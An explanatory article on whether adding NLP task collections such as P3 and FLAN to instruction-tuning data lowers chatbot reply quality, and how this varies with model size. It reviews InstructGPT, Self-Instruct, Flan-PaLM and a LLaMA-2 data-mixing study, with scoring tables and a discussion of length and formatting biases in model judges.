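# Does training on NLP task collections make chatbots worse, and does model size matter?

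## Task collections, chat data and how replies are scored

Instruction tuning trains a language model, which by itself only continues text, to respond to requests. Some of the training examples come from task collections such as P3 and FLAN, which recast older academic datasets (multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, classification labels) as instructions with short correct answers. Others come from chat data such as Alpaca or ShareGPT, which pairs the varied requests people make of an assistant with full written replies. Since 2022 several research groups have found that models trained on task collections, or on a mix of both, give worse open-ended replies than models trained on chat data alone.

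Researchers often call the quality of those replies "alignment". Here the word means how well a chatbot's answers score with human raters or a grading model, including on harmlessness where a study measures it. It does not refer to hidden goals or deception. Researchers disagree about what causes the loss and whether small and large models are affected in the same direction and by the same amount.

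### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out that this objective differs from what users want. A model can predict web pages very well and still ignore an instruction, because almost any text may follow an instruction on a web page.

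Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on pairs of a request *x* and a response *y*. The model adjusts its parameters to make the given response more probable. For a response of *T* tokens the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The model is trained to predict only the response, given the request, so whatever it learns about wording, format, length and where to stop comes from the responses.

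### How a task collection is made

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, came out of BigScience, a year-long open research workshop. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool P3's contributors used. It defines a prompt as a function that turns one row of an existing dataset into an input text and a target text. Each prompt is written as a template containing ordinary words, placeholders for the row's fields, and a separator between the input and the target.

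CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, is a simple example. One row in Hugging Face's *commonsense qa* has a question about where you put your grapes before checking out of a shop, five options, and the correct answer, B. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) includes a suitable template, written for a sister dataset, CoS-E. The prompt gives the question, then an instruction to choose the most suitable option, then the list of options. The target contains only the answer, in this case "grocery cart". In another version, the options are lettered A to E and the target is "B".

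The fill-in-the-blank items work the same way. In an example from BigScience's *Dataset Card for P3*, treasury workers move gold bars from a trolley to a safe, and the model must output which of the two a blank stands for. The target, "trolley", is tokenised as two tokens, the word and an end marker, so the SFT loss for that item has two terms.

| Kind of item | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
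|---|---|---|
| P3, multiple choice | "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", an instruction to choose, and five options | grocery cart |
| P3, fill in the blank | "In the sentence below, does the _ stand for safe or trolley?", and the sentence | trolley |
| Chat | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" | A full reply that sets out five ideas |

The chat request is one of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's contractors wrote the desired replies to requests like it, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set contained about 13,000 training prompts.

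P3's answers are short by design. Nayak and colleagues told template writers that the target should contain only the answer, and that an opening such as "The answer is" belonged in the input. They had found that variation in the target's format created needless ambiguity. Some targets are longer, because P3 includes summarisation and a few templates reverse a dataset's task, for instance by supplying the answer and asking for the reasons behind it. But the card lists only five summarisation datasets, compared with eighteen of multiple-choice questions, and Webson and colleagues cut every target off at 256 tokens.

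The requests differ as well as the answers. OpenAI's contractors sorted a sample of customers' prompts by type and labeled 45.6% as free generation, 11.2% as brainstorming, 3.5% as classification and 2.6% as questions to be answered from a supplied text.

### What the collections were for

Webson and colleagues built P3 to test whether a model could do tasks it had never trained on from an instruction alone, without worked examples (the "zero-shot" setting). P3 contains 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. They trained the T0 models on a subset of these prompts and held back four types of task, including natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though GPT-3 was about sixteen times larger. On tasks with answer options, the researchers counted the option the model rated most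 probable as its prediction, so T0 could do well on these tasks without composing a reply.

FLAN also aimed at generalisation from written instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 datasets, wrote ten templates for each and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test a 137-billion-parameter model on one cluster, they trained it on the others. Classification items ended with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, to specify the form of answer for a model that would otherwise respond in free text. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks, with the same goal.

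The three collections' makers judged them by accuracy on academic tasks. Their tests did not measure whether a person would enjoy reading the output.

### Alignment cost, and the comparisons that get confused with it

Let *S* be some score for the quality of a chatbot's replies and *N* the number of parameters in the model. The alignment cost of a task suite is then

C(N) = S(chat data, N) − S(chat data + task suite, N).

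C(N) is positive if training on the suite made the replies worse and negative if it improved them. Model size matters if C(N) changes sign, grows or shrinks as N increases.

The definition lets each experiment either add the suite to the chat data or hold the total number of examples fixed, so that every task item replaces a chat example. In the second design, a fall in *S* may come from the missing chat data rather than from the suite itself.

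Three comparisons appear in this literature, and writers sometimes cite one as evidence about another. As an invented example, suppose a base model scores 20 on a chat test, 30 after tuning on a task suite, 60 after tuning on chat data, and 57 after tuning on both.

- **Task-tuned against base:** the suite has gained 10 points.
- **Task-tuned against chat-tuned:** the suite trails by 30 points. This is the cost of replacing chat data altogether.
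- **Chat data with and without the suite:** the suite costs 3 points. This is C(N) as defined above.

All of these can be true of the same model. The gain over the base model alone doesn't show that task suites help chatbots, nor does the 30-point gap alone show that they should be left out of every mixture.

In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes on about 40 NLP tasks and compared them with their untuned versions. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. Because the comparison was with untuned models and the score was accuracy on NLP tasks, the result doesn't show how adding the task collection to chat data would affect a chatbot of either size.

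Alignment cost also differs from the better-known alignment tax, which is the reverse effect, a fall in benchmark performance that comes from training a model to be a good assistant. After the SFT stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on human preferences supplies the reward. Scores fell below GPT-3's on several public datasets, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these falls without lowering the contractors' ratings.

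The tax may also depend on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares models with and without a prompt that casts them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Elsewhere in the paper, the tax is small and hardly varies with size. These results measure benchmark skill, so any pattern in them may not carry over to C(N). The two losses are still linked in practice, because a developer who adds task data to recover benchmark accuracy may make the model's replies worse.

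### Human and machine judges

Everything now depends on *S*. The most direct way to measure it is to show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. A preference rate depends on which model is used for comparison. Rating scales avoid this by scoring each reply on its own, either overall or on separate qualities, such as the twelve skills in the FLASK rubric.

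Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most later studies use a model judge, a strong language model that scores or compares other models' replies. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalyses the benchmark's published verdicts, reports that GPT-4 as judge agrees with human evaluation more than 80% of the time. AlpacaEval sends 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). For each pair of replies, the judge estimates the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%.

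Win rates can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the small chat model Alpaca-7B has a win rate of 2.6%, so training on a task collection could lower it by at most 2.6 points, however much the replies got worse. A model near 50% could fall much further. Harm that appears to grow with model size may therefore partly reflect the low starting win rates of small models.

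The better-known problem is that judges tend to favor longer answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, describes a test using 23 answers that contained numbered lists, each padded with repetition. All the model judges sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. In the MT-Bench verdicts, win rate also tends to rise with answer length, for human judges as well as models.

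Dubois and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from this. They told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, or else to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its own standard replies. Its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).

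The model term represents the difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term represents how hard the request is. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two replies and flattens out when that difference is large. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the win rate expected if both replies had the same length. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.07).

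The judge's preference for long answers matters a great deal for task collections, because a model trained on one-word targets may well write short replies. An uncorrected win rate would then count that preference as part of the loss in alignment. But correcting for length may also hide some of the harm. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted influence on the verdict, and sometimes it is. If a reply is short because it leaves out the explanation the user wanted, though, its shortness is a defect, and a score that discounts length may discount that defect too. They also recognized that someone might truncate a model's worst replies so that the regression would attribute their low scores to length, so they restricted the length term to explaining only what the model term could not. It seems safest to use both scores, and to trust a loss most when it appears in both.

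Newer judges do not all share the old bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers in which one was an inflated version of the other, so that a fair judge should declare a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3-70B came out at +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40, GPT-4o near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 at −0.12, a slight preference for the concise version. (A summary list in the paper has all five preferring concision, which its own figures contradict.)

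Formatting swayed most of these judges more than length did. When shown the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, four of the five strongly preferred the markdown, while GPT-4o preferred it only slightly. Two human annotators chose the markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. This is a small study by a single author, but the bias is a problem here because correcting for length doesn't remove it, and P3's bare answers don't train a model to use headings or bullet points.

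## GPT-3 and PaLM tuned on task collections: better than the base model, worse than chat tuning

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of task collections on real users' requests as a side experiment in their work on InstructGPT. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and, separately, on T0++, a version of the data behind the T0 models. Their contractors then compared the two fine-tuned models with other GPT-3 models on prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted.

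T0++ contained 96 million examples and FLAN 1.2 million, so they cut T0++ to about 1 million to make the two runs comparable. Each run went through its examples once. To choose a checkpoint from each run, they scored the checkpoints' answers to validation prompts with their reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model trained to predict the contractors' rankings. Both chosen checkpoints had seen 896,000 examples. FLAN's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so longer training probably wouldn't have helped.

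Choosing the checkpoint by reward model score helped the models tuned on task collections, because it picked the checkpoint the contractors were most likely to like. Choosing by accuracy on academic tasks might have picked one that was good at labels but bad at conversation. The researchers chose their demonstration-tuned model in the same way, by reward model score.

### What the contractors preferred

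On a quality scale from 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 prompted with a prefix of examples that nudges it into following instructions. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best prefix, each experimenting for an hour, and the winner was decided by reward model scores. Fine-tuning on almost a million task examples therefore raised scores about as much as a couple of hours of prompt writing.

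Both models did worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's output to the demonstration-tuned model's 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time, each give or take 2 points. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as "slightly worse", which seems too mild when an equally good model would get 50%. (The contractors could also rank two replies as tied, so the other 70% or so may not all be outright losses.)

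The demonstration-tuned model outperformed the task-tuned models, though it trained on less than a quarter as many examples as each of them. It made 16 passes through about 12,700 prompts, for a total of about 204,000 examples counting repeats.

The contractors' demonstrations were fairly short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts the contractors had made up and 39 for prompts from customers. Asked to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list, one contractor wrote nine ingredients separated by commas. Plain GPT-3 continued the recipe instead, giving an oven temperature and a baking time. Short targets may be part of what's wrong with task collections, but they can't be the whole problem, because a model trained on many short demonstrations did well here.

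### The head-to-head with InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the task-tuned models directly with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, each give or take 4 points. InstructGPT learned from demonstrations instead of task collections, but it also went through reinforcement learning against the reward model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the data. Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with the demonstration-tuned model comes much closer, because all three had only supervised training.

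A rough calculation shows how much the reinforcement learning matters. Suppose each model has a strength *s*, and that the odds of one model's reply beating another's depend only on the difference:

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s(A) − s(B).

The reward model's training relies on the same assumption about individual replies. The T0 model won 26.8% of its comparisons with the demonstration-tuned model, which puts the demonstration-tuned model ahead by log(73.2/26.8), or about 1.0. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-tuned model 73.4% of the time, so it leads by a further log(73.4/26.6), also about 1.0. The demonstration-tuned model's lead over FLAN is slightly smaller, about 0.9. By this estimate, only around half of InstructGPT's advantage over the task-tuned models comes from the data.

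The assumption doesn't fit the data perfectly. Adding the two steps predicts that InstructGPT would beat the T0 model about 88% of the time, but contractors preferred it 79% of the time. Still, the split between the two steps is unlikely to be so wrong that reinforcement learning contributed nothing.

Even the cleaner comparison gave the demonstration-tuned model an advantage. Some of its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, although from different customers, and the team that wrote its demonstrations also judged the outputs. A second group of contractors, who had written no training data, had similar preferences when comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3. That makes it less likely that the result reflects one team's taste, though the check did not cover the FLAN and T0 models. Part of the advantage is legitimate, since developers collect chat data because it resembles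 what users ask for.

Length bias is less of a worry here than with many model judges, because the contractors' written guidance listed "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behavior. The contractors may still have preferred longer replies.

### Why the task collections fell short, according to OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. First, public datasets favor tasks with answers a program can check, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the inputs in public datasets have too little variety, at least of the kind that users would bring.

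If the first reason, the mismatch in tasks, explains the loss, the FLAN and T0 models should do about as well as their competitor on classification and worse on stories and lists of ideas. The published win rates for these models combine all types of prompt, so they can't confirm this. But if the test prompts had the same mix as the prompts the contractors categorized, and the T0 model tied on classification and question answering, it would have needed a win rate of only about 22% on everything else to reach its overall 26.8%. A loss confined to open-ended requests would therefore be worse than the average suggests.

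The 18% and 57% describe one group of users at one time. Their prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, not from finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward the employees' contacts. A company that uses a model mainly to sort support tickets would have a very different mix of prompts, and the FLAN model might have been the better choice for it.

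Ouyang and colleagues still saw a use for task collections. They argued that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both task collections and demonstrations, because academic tasks are also instructions that people want a model to follow. This was their opinion, and their experiment didn't test it, because the training sets for their FLAN and T0 models had no demonstrations. They also trained these two models at only one size.

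### The same gap without reinforcement learning

A second experiment on GPT-3 used only supervised training and had a similar result. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They started from 175 handwritten tasks, showed the model eight at a time, and asked it for new ones. After filtering, they fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on the remaining data, about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples. Alpaca later adapted this method. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's training data and on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, covering all the instructions in each.

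They then wrote 252 new instructions of the kind a user might give, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. The instruction writers graded the replies from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). Plain GPT-3 could hardly respond to the instructions. Both task-tuned models did better, and the model tuned on self-generated data beat both by a large margin. Its share of acceptable replies (grades A and B) was within 5 percentage points of that of an early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

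One of the researchers checked 200 examples of the self-generated data and found that only 54% were valid in every part, and 42% had a wrong or unacceptable output. The outputs averaged 19 words. Task collections draw on datasets whose answers people had mostly labeled with some care. The self-generated data still led to better results, with varied requests but noisy, fairly short answers. This suggests that the requests themselves matter a good deal, which fits the second of OpenAI's reasons.

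The ranking changed on academic tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 119 held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

| GPT-3 fine-tuned on | ROUGE-L on held-out academic tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GPT-3) | 6.8 |
| T0 data | 37.9 |
| Self-generated data | 39.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
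| Self-generated data, with Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

On the academic tasks, the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored almost 10 points higher than the model trained on self-generated data, but it did much worse on the user-style instructions. The T0 model was only 2 points behind the self-generated-data model on the academic tasks, and it also did much worse on the user-style instructions. Anyone choosing a chatbot by the academic benchmark alone would have picked the wrong model. The last row gives some support to combining the two kinds of data, but only for academic tasks, where academic training data was already expected to help.

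This experiment also gave its own method an advantage. The researchers who proposed the method wrote the test instructions and graded the answers, and they and their labmates had written the 175 starting tasks. Their grades agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Still, that advantage probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, especially since OpenAI's contractors had found a gap in the same direction.

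### Flan-PaLM against PaLM

In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google fine-tuned PaLM, a base model with up to 540 billion parameters, on a much larger version of FLAN to make Flan-PaLM. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the collection had 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets, and Flan-PaLM beat PaLM on benchmarks by an average of 9.4%. People also compared the two models' replies to open-ended requests. They rated Flan-PaLM above PaLM nearly 80% of the time, in areas that included creativity and reasoning about a given context, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*.

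In *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, a post announcing a later model, Chung's co-author Yi Tay pointed out how surprising this is. He listed Flan's mainly academic tasks and typically short outputs as a limitation, but noted that the human evaluation still found an improvement in open-ended generation, including creative writing and explanation.

Contractors at OpenAI chose InstructGPT over a task-tuned model 79% of the time. Testers at Google chose a task-tuned model over an untuned base model nearly 80% of the time, and in OpenAI's experiment, task tuning also improved on the base model.

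| Task-tuned model | Compared with | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 | Plain GPT-3 | Task-tuned model better |
| Flan-PaLM | Plain PaLM | Task-tuned model preferred nearly 80% of the time |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 | GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt | About equal |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations | Task-tuned model preferred 29.8% of the time |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations | Task-tuned model preferred 26.8% of the time |

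Google's evaluation did not include a PaLM tuned on chat data, so its results don't conflict with the last two rows. Plain base models are also easy to beat. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. Learning to attempt the request and then stop fixes the most obvious of these faults, even if the model learned this from multiple-choice questions.

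Flan-PaLM's margin over its base model looks larger than GPT-3's. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the task-tuned versions 78% or 79% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, they would have preferred the task-tuned versions to plain GPT-3 about 60% of the time. That figure is an estimate, and the two companies used different base models, prompts and raters.

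The training data differed too. Longpre and Roberts (2023) explain in *The Flan Collection* that the version used for Flan-PaLM combined the original FLAN with P3 and Natural Instructions, and added dialog, program synthesis and complex reasoning. Some of its prompts ask for an explanation along with the answer, so the model was trained on worked reasoning as well as bare labels. In the paper's tests on 3-billion-parameter models, this collection beat the original FLAN, T0++ and Super-NaturalInstructions on every set of benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure accuracy on academic tasks, and the GPT-3 results suggest that we shouldn't use them to judge chat quality. Still, GPT-3 tuned on the newer collection might well have done better than 29.8% against the demonstration-tuned model, most likely because of the dialog and explanations.

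## Adding P3 to chat and code data in LLaMA-2 7B and 13B

In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how a chatbot's replies change when the task collection P3 is added to its chat data, using two sizes of the same base model. None of the experiments on GPT-3 or PaLM measured this. The team later presented a revised version, *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Renxi Wang led this work, while a different group, led by Yizhong Wang, ran the Self-Instruct experiment on GPT-3.

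### Eight combinations of training data

The experiment used three datasets. Alpaca (A) has 52,000 varied requests, with replies written by one of OpenAI's models. CodeAlpaca (C) has 20,000 programming requests. P3 (P) supplied the academic tasks. Including or omitting each dataset gives eight combinations, counting the base model with no fine-tuning. Each model is named after its datasets, so "AP" is the model trained on Alpaca and P3.

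P3's datasets vary widely in size, so Wang and colleagues first took 1,000 examples from each subtask, about 660,000 in all. They then drew 20,000 examples at random from each of the three sources. The P3 sample therefore had only about 30 examples per subtask but covered nearly all of them. They fine-tuned Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models for two passes over each training set, in batches of 64.

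Each source always contributed 20,000 examples, so adding P3 did not reduce the amount of chat data. The difference between A and AP is therefore the alignment cost C(N) defined earlier. Adding P3 did make training longer, though. The A model had about 625 updates, the AP model 1,250 and the ACP model 1,875, and longer training might harm replies whatever the extra data is. But adding CodeAlpaca to Alpaca also doubled the training, and the chat score rose by 0.6 points at 7B and 1.6 at 13B, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain a fall in the chat score.

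The group chose these datasets partly because they differ in variety. P3 consists mainly of five types of task, including question answering, classification and summarisation. They sorted Alpaca by the main verb of each instruction, which they identified with a grammatical parser. This gave about 1,000 types, and the most common were "generate", "create" and "describe".

The two counts aren't comparable. P3's five types are broad categories from the dataset's documentation, and one of them, question answering, ranges from science exams to film plots. Counting both datasets the same way, whether by verb or by broad category, would make the gap between P3's five types and Alpaca's 1,000 much smaller. Alpaca is probably still more varied than P3, but not by a factor of 200.

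### How FLASK scores a reply

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) divided the quality of a reply into twelve skills, because different requests call for different things, such as a complete explanation of photosynthesis or the right answer to a sum. For each test prompt, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most. A judge, also GPT-4 by default, then read the prompt, a reference answer and the model's reply, commented on the reply, and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of the three skills.

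The rubric defines each score in words. On completeness, a reply with no specifics or examples scores 1, and a thorough explanation with several examples scores 5. On insightfulness, an overly simple reply scores 1, and a surprisingly creative one scores 5.

Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human labelers on 200 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.67 when GPT-4 gave a single score instead of one for each skill. GPT-4 was a much more reliable judge of some skills than others, with correlations of 0.90 for logical correctness, 0.59 for insightfulness and 0.22 for readability. Humans also hardly agreed with one another about readability (their agreement was 0.09, where 0 is chance level).

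Scoring skills separately also reduced the judge's preference for long replies, but did not eliminate it. The researchers had GPT-3.5 pad its own replies without changing their content. GPT-4 left its score unchanged more often when it used the skill rubric than when it gave a single overall score. This comparison excluded completeness and conciseness, which should depend on length.

FLASK is only partly a chat test. Of its 1,740 prompts, 724 come from four sets of assistant-style requests, including the 252 written for Self-Instruct. Most of the others come from academic datasets, which should suit a model trained on P3 better than real users' requests would.

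Wang and colleagues kept the eight most common skills and dropped every prompt that called for any other skill, which left 1,180 prompts. Harmlessness was one of the four dropped skills, so the experiment can't show whether P3 makes a chatbot more or less safe. They used GPT-4 as the judge and rescaled its scores to 0–100. Every published chat score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that they multiplied an average on the 1-to-5 scale by 20. If so, the lowest possible score is 20, and a score of 60 means 3 out of 5.

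### The fall in chat scores

| Training data | Average chat score, 7B | Average chat score, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (A) | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca + P3 (AP) | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca (C) | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| CodeAlpaca + P3 (CP) | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca (AC) | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca + P3 (ACP) | 59.6 | 61.4 |
| P3 alone (P) | 45.8 | 47.8 |

Wang and colleagues reported that adding P3 lowered the average by 2.8 points at 7B and 3.6 at 13B. They did not explain the calculation, but each figure equals the mean of the drops from A to AP and from C to CP, which are 2.4 and 3.2 at 7B and 3.0 and 4.2 at 13B. Their figures leave out a third comparison available in the table, AC to ACP.

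| P3 added to | Loss at 7B | Loss at 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2.4 points (4.0%) | 3.0 points (4.7%) |
| CodeAlpaca | 3.2 points (5.6%) | 4.2 points (6.7%) |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 1.6 points (2.6%) | 4.2 points (6.4%) |

Including the third comparison brings the mean loss to 2.4 points at 7B and 3.8 at 13B, and widens the gap between the two sizes from 0.8 points to 1.4. The percentages are fractions of the published scores. If the scale starts at 20, the percentage losses are about one and a half times as large, between 4% and 10%.

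It is fairly certain that adding P3 lowers the score. The score fell in all six comparisons, which involve twelve different models. If P3 made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 64 times, though this estimate is rough because the comparisons share their test prompts and their sample of P3. The size of each loss is much less certain. The group reported no repeated runs or error bars, so a single difference of two or three points could be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

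The three-point loss from adding P3 is nearly as large as the 3.4 points the Alpaca model gained when it went from 7B to 13B. In all three comparisons, the 13B model with P3 scored within a point of the 7B model without it, so adding P3 cancelled most of the improvement in chat quality from nearly doubling the model's size. In scores published by Ye and colleagues, averaged over the same eight skills and put on the same scale, the open chatbot Vicuna-13B trailed GPT-3.5 by about 9.6 points, around three times the loss from adding P3. This comparison is approximate because they scored those models on all of FLASK's prompts.

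Replacing the chat data with P3 lowered scores far more than adding P3 to it. The model trained on P3 alone scored 14.8 points below the Alpaca model at 7B and 16.2 points below it at 13B, five or six times the drop from adding P3. Most of that deficit came from the missing chat data, since adding 20,000 Alpaca examples to the P3 examples raised the 7B model's score from 45.8 to 58.2.

The CodeAlpaca results suggest that P3's narrow range of requests isn't the only reason for its poor results. CodeAlpaca contains only programming tasks, and the group described both it and P3 as less varied than Alpaca. Yet the 7B model trained only on code scored 57.4, over 11 points above the one trained only on P3, and adding code to Alpaca improved the replies. The form of P3's answers probably matters too. The GPT4All team had already dropped P3 from its chatbot's training data, apparently to improve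 the chatbot's replies.

The group wrote that all three kinds of training data improved alignment in chat over the base model, but they never scored the base model, because it couldn't follow instructions. The claim is plausible for P3, given the results on GPT-3 and PaLM. But an untuned LLaMA-2 with a good prompt might have done about as well as the model trained on P3 alone, just as GPT-3 with a good prompt did about as well as its task-tuned versions.

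### Which skills fell most

The next table shows the average of the three comparisons at each model size, and how each skill's score varied with reply length across the twelve models Ye and colleagues tested.

| Skill | Mean loss at 7B | Mean loss at 13B | Correlation with reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0.76 |
| Factuality | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| Readability | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
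| Comprehension | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.48 |
| Completeness | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| Commonsense understanding | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.38 |
| Conciseness | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.73 |
| Logical correctness | −0.1 (a slight gain) | 2.9 | 0.15 |

Insightfulness fell most at both sizes. Scores fell in 45 of the 48 comparisons behind this table (eight skills, three pairs, two sizes). The exceptions were two gains in logical correctness at 7B and one small gain in conciseness at 13B.

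Shorter replies could account for part of this. Insightfulness correlates with length more closely than any other skill, and conciseness and logical correctness, which do not rise much with length, lost the least on average. But completeness correlates with length almost as closely as insightfulness and fell only about half as far at 13B, while factuality fell further than its modest correlation would suggest. The correlations come from only twelve models, and the better models may have written more, so the correlations don't isolate the judge's bias.

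Training on P3 alone also lowered conciseness, by 13.0 points at 7B and 13.6 at 13B compared with Alpaca alone. Shorter replies can't explain this drop. The rubric defines conciseness as the absence of unnecessary information, so if P3 had only made the replies shorter, their scores should have held steady or improved. The replies may have contained irrelevant or repeated text. Or GPT-4 may have marked bad replies down on every skill, although it is instructed in FLASK to judge each skill separately. In that case, a general drop in quality would lower every score in the table, and the differences between skills would mean less than they appear to.

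Readability scores fell by more than 22 points at both model sizes after training on P3 alone, but they call for similar caution because GPT-4's ratings agreed least with people's on this skill.

On logical correctness, which applies to requests with one right answer, the 7B model trained on P3 alone scored 47.2, almost matching the Alpaca model's 47.6. On completeness, it scored 19 points lower than the Alpaca model. So it could find answers about as well as the Alpaca model but was much worse at explaining them.

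Ye and colleagues found something similar with a different task collection and an older base model. They compared five versions of LLaMA 13B, one trained on the newer FLAN collection and the others on chat or code data. The FLAN model was worst on most skills. When they kept only test prompts whose reference answer was shorter than five words, it performed about as well as the others. They concluded that the FLAN model did worse because it failed to write long responses, not because it had lost ability.

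The 13B results from the P3 experiment fit that conclusion less well. The model trained on P3 alone scored 4.2 points below Alpaca on logical correctness. Adding P3 to CodeAlpaca lowered the score by 4.2 points, and adding it to Alpaca and CodeAlpaca together lowered it by 4.0. Being unable to write long answers shouldn't matter much when the request has a definite answer. Either P3 did some harm to the larger model's reasoning, or the larger model benefited more from writing out its steps and P3 discouraged it from doing so. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and differences of this size on one skill might not appear in a second training run.

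### What P3 bought in return

A developer might accept slightly worse replies if benchmark results improved. Wang and colleagues tested each model on six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (science questions), WinoGrande (filling a blank with the right noun), PIQA (everyday physics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), RACE (reading comprehension) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). They also used HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python functions that are run against tests. The HumanEval scores below are the percentage of single attempts that passed.

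| P3 added to | NLP average, 7B | NLP average, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.64 → 58.15 | 58.75 → 61.13 | 13.72 → 4.63 | 15.43 → 0.30 |
| Alpaca | 56.91 → 56.94 | 60.97 → 60.98 | 13.48 → 13.84 | 15.06 → 8.29 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.17 → 57.94 | 60.72 → 61.89 | 16.22 → 16.77 | 17.87 → 18.23 |
| Both | 56.08 → 57.07 | 59.50 → 61.03 | 17.50 → 15.98 | 17.07 → 20.24 |

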